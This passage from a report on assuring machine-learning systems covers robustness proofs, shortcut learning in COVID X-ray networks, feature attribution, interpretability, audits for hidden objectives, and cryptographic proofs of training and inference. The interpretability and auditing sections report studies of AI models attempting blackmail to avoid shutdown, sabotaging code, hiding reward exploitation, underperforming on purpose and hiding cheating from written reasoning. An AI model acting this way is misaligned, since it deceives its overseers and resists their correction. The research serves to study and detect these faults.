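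A change of 1.23 is enough to turn one black pixel pure green. Spreading it evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical test image changes each value by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in brightness that a screen can show. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network 1,000 times for each image, and the noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 49% of test images with a guarantee for changes of up to 0.5.

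### The dispute over specifications

All of these methods need someone to write down the property first. The designers of ACAS Xu could do this because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pedestrian detector's inputs are the colour values of pixels. Nobody has a formula that uses these values to separate images containing a pedestrian from those that don't, which is largely why people train networks for the task.

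Some researchers think this obstacle can be overcome. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about the world model rather than the world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model.

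The competition's benchmarks support the first group where the physics is well understood. In one benchmark, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the properties to be proved limit how far its predictions may violate physical and operating constraints, such as the maximum power flow on a line. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 queries and refuted six. But a world model of city traffic would have to go far beyond this and include how drivers and pedestrians behave.

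For perception, the critics are right that nobody proves the property people want. Verifiers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of a photograph that a person has labelled. Such a proof can't cover a pedestrian who isn't in the labelled photographs, and the alterations are often tiny. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

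Another substitute uses a second network to generate the images. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The image generator produces the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other visual differences. The verifier can then check the controller on every image the generator can produce within a given range of positions. In 2026, nine tools resolved all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. The generator is a working world model for perception, which counts against the claim that none can be built. But if it can't produce a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof doesn't cover that case, and only comparison with real photographs can show how much the generator leaves out.

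The approach is weaker for language. The sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark represents each question and its paraphrases as points in a 30-dimensional space and uses the smallest box that contains them. The network must give the right answer everywhere in the box, and this property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a failing point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. So neither a proof nor a counterexample settles whether the classifier recognises the question.

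Proof can still be useful for perception despite the critics' argument, because a partial property can expose a serious fault. The firm in the wheel example can't define a cracked wheel mathematically, but it could require the network's answer to stay the same however the pixels in a marked patch of a photograph change, whether or not the patch contains chalk. A network that relied on the chalk would fail. However, someone would have to suspect that the network relies on chalk before they could write this requirement.

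Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of the perception network. For a car, they might prove that the controller always stops in time if the network locates every obstacle to within half a metre. They don't have to define a pedestrian for this proof, but they do have to measure how often the network's error exceeds half a metre. The safety claim is then only as strong as the test data behind that measurement.

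## Whether the model decides for acceptable reasons

A contract can require a model to decide "on sound principles", but an auditor can test that requirement only after turning it into claims that an observation could refute. The table gives four such claims, with examples from the wheel model.

| Claim | What would refute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses only permitted and relevant inputs | Scrambling a forbidden input changes the output | The answer changes when someone blanks out the depot's name |
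| The output stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes | Two inputs that differ only in that feature get different answers | A wheel fails with a chalk cross and passes without it |
| The output moves in the direction that domain knowledge requires | Making an input worse in one respect improves its score | A longer crack lowers the predicted risk |
| The stated reasons match what drives the output | Changing something the explanation leaves out changes the answer | The report cites a crack, but the answer depends on the chalk |

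One counterexample refutes any of these claims about all inputs. If the model passes every test, the claim has been checked only for the inputs tried. Checking it for all inputs requires a formal proof, which is possible only if the model is small enough. The result also applies only to the checkpoint tested, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

Deleting a field from the data does not delete the information if other inputs reveal it. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so a hospital that removes the "sex" field may still have a model that uses sex. An auditor can check whether the permitted inputs reveal a forbidden attribute by training a second model to predict it from them. If the second model succeeds, the original model could be using the attribute, and the auditor has to test whether it does.

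### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks had learned. They had to build their own because the original researchers had published instructions rather than trained models. By the time a journal published the study in 2021, they had audited hundreds of networks, according to the news site Physics World.

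Their first data set copied the design of the earlier studies. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The second data set had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from one region of Spain.

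Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, said the networks' accuracy halved. But the study measured AUC, so "half" probably refers to the margin above 0.5, the score for guessing. On that reading, a nearly perfect network would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set, although the team had expected the Spanish images to offer fewer shortcuts because their sources were so similar.

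The team ruled out two innocent explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap, so excess complexity did not cause it. It also remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the letters that radiographers add to mark the left or right side of the body. The team then trained a different kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed the letters and the borders. The original networks reliably classified the redrawn images as positive.

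Finally, the team edited images by hand. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative image rose by a factor of about a million, and those for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. An edit can affect a network just by making the image look odd, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the odds for the negative image more.

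Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. The position of the patient's shoulders, for instance, affected the predictions and differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this, rather than measuring it, from the half of the performance that disappeared and from shortcuts that could explain part of the rest.

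Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any network trained on them. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding no shortcuts rules out only the kinds that were tested.

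*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that collecting more data does not necessarily help. A million more photographs of chalked wheels would only make chalk look like a more reliable cue. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, so that the source of an image no longer reveals whether the case is positive.

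### Effects that should go one way

Experts often can't write down a full specification, but they may know which way a prediction should move when a feature changes. In their prostate cancer study, Vallon and colleagues turned such knowledge into a test. Five clinicians filled in a survey about how each feature should affect a patient's chance of surviving ten years after treatment. From their answers, the team chose nine features for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival, all else being equal. These included age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker.

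The team then trained an ordinary model on 68,345 patients and checked it with partial dependence plots. To draw one for tumour stage, they set every test patient's stage to the lowest value and averaged the predictions, then did the same for each higher stage. In the plots for stage, PSA and one measure of how abnormal the cancer cells looked, predicted survival rose in places where it should have fallen. Scarce data can't fully explain these rises, because some occurred at values that many patients had.

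When the team made the model obey the nine rules during training, its AUC was still 0.77. Rules that contradicted the clinicians' expectations did reduce performance, which suggests that the original rules didn't because they were broadly right, not because the model could obey any rule without performing worse.

A partial dependence plot can miss violations because it shows an average. Suppose a higher stage lowers predicted survival by four points for three-quarters of patients and raises it by four points for the rest. The average falls by two points, so the plot looks correct even though the model gets the direction wrong for a quarter of patients. To check whether the rule holds for individuals, an auditor has to change the stage and compare predictions for each patient. Building the rule into the model avoids this problem because the rule then applies to every patient.

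### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

If nobody knows which feature to test, a developer may use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The saliency maps in the X-ray study are one form. Another common form uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of a joint project.

Suppose the wheel model gives a photograph a 90% chance of withdrawal. If the software hides both the chalk cross and a dark line on the wheel, the model gives 10%. With only the chalk visible it gives 60%, and with only the line visible it gives 30%. The credit for each feature depends on which one the software reveals first, so the Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

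| Order | Points added by chalk | Points added by line |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Line first | 90 − 30 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 55 | 25 |

The two averages add up to 80, the full difference between 10% and 90%. With 20 features there are more than 10¹⁸ orders, so software such as SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, uses shortcuts or estimates. The result also depends on how a feature is hidden. Usually the software replaces the feature's value with values from a set of comparison cases, and using a different set can change how much credit each feature gets.

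Other methods are quicker but less principled. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe one called LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's answers. They warn that a tiny change to the input can alter explanations of this kind.

One well-known result against relying on attribution comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that showed the network's reasons should change completely. Maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects in the image, which they would do for almost any network.

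The other result is mathematical. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure alone. At the comparison value of 120, the risk is 10%, and at the patient's value of 160 it is 30%. The shares of credit have to add up to the difference, so blood pressure gets all 20 points. It gets the same credit whether the risk is still rising at 160 or peaked at 150 and is now falling, although a slightly lower blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

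Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues generalised this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They proved that for flexible classes of model, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at answering questions like this one or detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly, here by entering a blood pressure of 155.

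Defenders of attribution can reply that its results were always meant to be tested further. In the X-ray study, the saliency maps suggested that the side markers mattered, and swapping the markers confirmed it. The objections matter little for this use, because a misleading map leads to a wasted experiment rather than a false conclusion. But a map that misses a shortcut gives researchers no reason to test for it, so maps that show no shortcuts are poor evidence that a model's reasons are good.

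Explanations can also be misleading if experts can't interpret them. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians pairs of SHAP charts for a total of 216 patients. One chart in each pair came from the model that followed the nine rules, and the other came from the model that didn't. The clinicians were more likely to choose the rule-following model when the two charts differed more. That is encouraging, but only one clinician saw each patient's charts, so the experiment can't show how much clinicians would agree.

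Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe explanations with a guarantee. Each identifies a set of features such that, if they stay the same, no permitted change to the others can alter the answer. If the chalk pixels alone guaranteed "withdraw", the railway would have proof of a bad reason. But finding these sets requires formal verification, so the method has the same difficulty with large networks.

### Reading and changing internal representations

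Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent and then change them to see whether the output changes as expected.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it computes:

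J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The activations at layer ℓ are written h_ℓ, and those at the last layer h_final. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final, for the same token and later ones, on average over a thousand texts. To read a set of activations, the researcher multiplies them by J_ℓ and applies the model's normal output step. This produces a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

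Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the network, the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether "spider" played a part in the calculation or was only a by-product, the researchers replaced its pattern with an equally strong "ant" pattern, and the answer changed to 6.

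In a larger test, the model had to pick an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Replacing the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

This kind of intervention can reveal a reason that behaviour alone would not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did in 180 runs. When they suppressed the patterns for about thirty words connected with tests, such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the next 180 runs. In most of the others, the model still rejected blackmail as wrong in its written reasoning, so detecting the test explained only part of the good behaviour.

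The lens also picked up planted faults. Researchers had trained one model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model was given an ordinary programming request, the words the lens listed at the start of its reply included "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately", while the list for an unmodified model had nothing similar. Before using such lists as evidence, an auditor would need to know how often these words appear in the lists for harmless models across many requests.

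A clean reading is weaker evidence, because the lens misses much of the model's processing. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. The basic lens also detects only concepts that the model represents with a single token.

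Anthropic obtained the results on its own models, but it has released code for the method. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This reproduction supports the technique, but not yet the findings about safety.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found this hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

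Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and nobody can repeat the exercise once the participants know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

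| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts for the model to continue a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts for the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that fix the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing tool | 30.9% |
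| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

More access did not always help. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use well. The agent never tried the manual version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The changes meant to increase honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on these. A better agent might avoid such mistakes, so it is hard to conclude that access to a model's internals is worth little, particularly since the three successful human teams had it. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that a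 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others found that access through prompts alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

An auditor can use these rates to estimate how much a clean audit should lower the probability of a hidden fault. Suppose the auditor starts by giving a model a 10% chance of having such a fault, and the audit would expose it 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, that probability should fall to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, it should fall only to about 8%.

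Results in practice may be better or worse. Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses. The agent had to submit ten guesses every time, so it would have reported ten faults in a harmless model, and someone would have to investigate each one.

### Reasoning in writing

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the most direct evidence of their reasons. This reasoning is faithful if it includes what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

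The remaining cases refute the claim that the stated reasons match what drives the output. They don't show that the model set out to deceive, because a network can use a hint without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of silent calculation when they told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence.

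Written reasoning is more useful when a task is too hard to do silently. The same model had difficulty with a longer calculation while also holding another concept in its activations, so a complicated harmful plan might have to appear in the text, where a monitor can catch it. Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than innocent reasoning.

Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to cheat without writing about it. Because a change in training can have this effect, an argument that relies on monitoring requires a new faithfulness measurement for each successor model.

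### Whether good behaviour is enough

Some people doubt that a model's reasons matter if it performs well. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments because of their results. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone understood how. On this view, a hospital should choose the model that makes the fewest mistakes in a careful trial. If the hospital demands an explanation, it could reject a better model for a worse one whose explanation merely sounds good, and Adebayo's results show how easily that could happen.

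The main reply is that tests can miss rare and new conditions. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 photographs, a test of 2,995 photographs has only about a 3% chance of including it. London's side can correctly answer that such a failure hardly affects the error rate while the condition stays rare. But the condition would become common if the railway opened a depot where inspectors don't use chalk. If the railway knew that the model relied on chalk, it could predict the failure before any wheel cracked. Aspirin is different because it works through the same chemistry in every hospital, while a network that reads side markers depends on how each hospital labels its X-rays.

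The value of evidence about a model's reasons depends on how the model will be used. Ordinary testing is probably enough for a model that sorts holiday photographs, because conditions change slowly and users notice mistakes. Ordinary testing is not enough where an untested condition could cause a disaster, or where the model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Evidence about reasons can also help with an individual complaint. If an AI tool rejects a job applicant's CV and she suspects it did so because of her sex, the employer could run the CV again with a man's name and the same qualifications. If the result changes, her suspicion was right. If it doesn't, the tool could still be using something else in the CV that reveals her sex, such as the name of a girls' school, so the employer would have to change that too.

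## Records of the data and the training process

Some important facts about a model don't show in its parameters or its answers. A high score means little if the test cases were also in the training data, and an outsider often can't tell from the checkpoint whether they were. The checkpoint also doesn't show who labelled the examples or how many candidate models the developers tried before choosing this one. Assessors therefore ask how the developers made a model, even when they can't interpret the model itself.

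Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that inspecting a finished model cannot always rule out behaviour that someone planted in it. A buyer who worries about this may learn more from a reliable record of who could change the data, the code and the checkpoint than from further inspection.

### What each stage of development leaves behind

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), gives a detailed scheme for keeping such records. It divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces documents that support a particular claim, and the claims together form an assurance case for the learned component.

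| Stage | Main records | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the component's share of the safety requirements | The component meets its share in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model; results of expert review or simulation | The targets capture what the system needs |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of how the team produced them, and validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
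| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the way the team developed it are appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers never saw, and a justification of those data | The model meets its targets on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions and results from tests on the final hardware | The installed model still meets the requirements, and the operator will manage any assumption that fails |

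Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They use the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement to detect any stop sign within 80 metres on the car's path in 95% of video frames. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

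In the second stage, the three original requirements become a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false detections and position errors, and the detector has to reach the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A combined score could stay above 0.90 while the detector fails one of the original requirements, so the team has to show that meeting the target is enough to meet all three.

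The car is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. It also records how it trained the people who drew boxes around the signs, and adds synthetic images because too few real ones show heavy rain. In the development log, the team explains why it started from a network built for a self-driving truck and how it chose among the many candidates that met the requirements.

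For verification, a separate group looks for realistic cases that might defeat the detector and does not show them to the developers. Otherwise, the developers could train the model to pass those particular images without fixing the general fault. Finally, the team repeats the tests on the car's computer, because that computer needs a lighter software library that stores the parameters less precisely.

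Records can also show when an earlier stage needs reopening. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, which led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts. These cases show that the method is workable for conventional learned components, mainly those trained on labelled examples. They don't show that models developed this way fail less often. Paterson and colleagues also list an open question, which is how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

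### Counting examples by condition

A data record should show whether the examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use and whether they cover the whole operational domain. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, an imbalance that a count by sex reveals. To check coverage of several conditions at once, developers can divide the operational domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each.

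Suppose a verification set contains 6,000 images of stop signs, of which the detector misses 60, or 1%. The images fall into nine cells:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 3,200 | 600 | 900 |
| Light rain | 750 | 140 | 210 |
| Heavy rain | 188 | 12 | 0 |

No image shows a stop sign in heavy rain at night. If 2% of the signs that the car meets are in those conditions, and the 1% miss rate holds for the rest, the overall miss rate can't exceed about 3%, even if the detector misses every sign in heavy rain at night. The average would still be below 5%, but there is no evidence for those conditions to support a claim that the detector works in every listed condition. The evidence for heavy rain at dusk is also weak, because twelve images without a miss are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 22%.

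An empty cell means that the developer has to find more evidence or make a narrower claim. The detector may still work there, since networks often handle combinations missing from their training data. The developer could photograph signs on rainy nights, or simulate the rain and show that the simulation is realistic. The developer could instead exclude heavy rain at night from the claim, but the car would then need a reliable way to recognise those conditions and stop driving itself.

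The number of cells grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 cells. Showing that the miss rate in one cell is below 5% takes 59 independent images without a miss, so covering every cell would take about a million images. They accept that most practical systems can't achieve complete coverage, and ask developers to explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable.

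Counts can also make the data look more varied than they are. The 188 daytime images in heavy rain might be video frames of only three signs. The labels may be wrong too. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when the three specialists who labelled the images settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.

The choice of conditions matters most. For the wheel model, a table of depots and weather might have looked complete, but a table of labels and chalk marks would have shown that almost all withdrawn wheels had chalk on them. Similarly, the positive and negative images in DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 data set came from different sources, so two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis contained no images. Counting can therefore reveal some shortcuts before training, if someone thinks to count the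 right feature.

### Proving that a record is true

The developer writes most of these records and could falsify them. The simplest protection is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer publishes the hash of a data set, log or checkpoint, anyone who later receives the file can check that it hasn't changed. This takes very little computation for a model of any size, but it doesn't show whether the log entries were true when the developer published the hash.

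A digital signature also proves who vouched for the file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes cameras that sign each photograph as they take it. If the photograph is cropped, the camera's signature no longer matches it, so the buyer has to trust the editing software or ask for a proof that cropping was the only change.

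Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to show that the developer carried out the training. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data used between them. For each pass through the data, a verifier repeats the intervals in which the parameters changed most and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. It chooses these intervals because a forger who skips part of the training is likely to need large jumps. Repeating 50 of 1,000 intervals takes about 5% of the original computation. The check could miss a faked interval in which the parameters changed only slightly.

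The verifier needs the data and the saved parameters, which many developers won't share. Different hardware also rounds numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Researchers later found ways to exploit this tolerance to forge records with less computation than training requires.

A zero-knowledge proof can avoid both problems, because it uses cryptography to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first commits to a data set and a model, usually with something like a hash, and then proves that the stated training program produces that model from that data. *ZKBoost* (2026) sets out the guarantee for a kind of decision-tree model, which is that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a data set from which the program produces the model.

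*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proving a training run much harder than proving a single output, because training is long and often random. Balan and colleagues report that one system, zkDL, takes under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues report that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per update for an image network called VGG-11. At that rate, proving 10,000 updates would take about 104 days. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques.

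Fine-tuning is easier to verify if it changes only a small set of added parameters. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports total proving times of 122 to 249 seconds for the forward calculation, the gradients and the parameter update, steps that a fine-tuning run normally repeats many times. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that also fails if the developer uses a forbidden example or skips an update.

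Even a complete proof of training does not show that the data were good. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer forges the data set. Balan and colleagues found no complete way to verify the steps that turn raw material into training data. A developer could also train a hundred models and prove the training of whichever one it preferred.

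Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on a test, which is easier than proving how the model was trained. An auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and the developer commits to a checkpoint. The auditor then reveals the test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. With 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. This procedure gives evidence about the test rather than the training, but it stops the developer from adjusting the model after seeing the test text.

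### Proving which model answered

Most customers use large models over the internet, so they can't check the model file. The provider might test one model and serve a cheaper one. A proof of inference shows that the parameters behind a published commitment produced a particular reply. If an independent tester examined the model under the same commitment, the customer knows the test results apply to the model that produced the reply.

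Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a layer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each 5,000 by 5,000, and the provider claims the answer is C. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead choose a random list r of 5,000 numbers and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes 75 million. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass, because the provider had to commit to it before seeing r. Practical systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, so that the checker doesn't need the parameters.

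The time a proof takes varies widely. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads, with only 16 tokens of text. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could reveal the parameters, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already public.

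FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the parameters secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, and the overhead is 72 to 94 times the normal computation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

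These are large improvements, but the overhead is still high enough that providers will probably prove only selected replies. Randomly checking parts of the calculation takes much less computation but gives the customer a weaker guarantee. One such method, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older full proof took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

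The proof also has to cover the same version of the model as the tests. Sable and FlashProve both replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes the model. Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply by default. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match.

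### Does a good process make a good model?

The main objection to all these records is that a careful process can still produce a bad model. The wheel firm could complete every AMLAS document, prove that it trained on the declared photographs, and still deliver a network that detects chalk. Hawkins and colleagues themselves say that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. The retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues strengthen the objection. Their 50 image classifiers would have had identical development records except for the random seed, yet they performed very differently on pixelated images.

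Defenders of process evidence can cite aviation, which has long relied partly on how engineers write and check software because nobody can test a flight control program for a billion hours. Developers who follow the DO-178C guidance write down requirements, review and test their work, and control versions, with more demanding checks for more critical functions. Airliners have flown safely for decades with software developed this way.

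That success owes a lot to traceability, which lets engineers find the code for each requirement, trace the code back to the requirements, and question any part that no requirement explains. Much of this evidence comes from reading the code itself, although people call it "process evidence".

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain in a NASA report, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, that engineers can't readily trace requirements in the same way for learned models, particularly for perception, because data take the place of detailed specifications. For example, an engineer can trace the requirement "detect stop signs in heavy rain" to 200 photographs, but not to particular parameters. It also makes little sense to ask which requirement a single parameter serves, so a reviewer has no equivalent of finding a suspicious line of code.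 Agogino and colleagues add that the usual performance scores are also hard to relate to safety objectives.

The analogy holds for everything around the learned parameters. The programs that train and run the network are ordinary software, and reviewers can check labels, data sources, version numbers and the separation of test data from training data. But the analogy fails for the learned behaviour, because no comparable service record shows that careful development makes failures rare.

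Process evidence is therefore better at undermining a claim than at establishing one. If the log shows that the 20,000 test photographs were also in the training set, the wheel network's 98% score is almost no evidence of how it will perform on new photographs. If the log shows they weren't, the score is a fair estimate of how often the network agrees with the depots, but the railway still has to find out whether the network can detect a crack.

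## Combining the evidence into one argument

The railway in the wheel example can't base its decision on a test score, a proof or a development log alone, because each is evidence about a different question. Someone has to show how the evidence fits together and where the reasoning could fail. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in an assurance case, which they call a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

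### The parts of an assurance case

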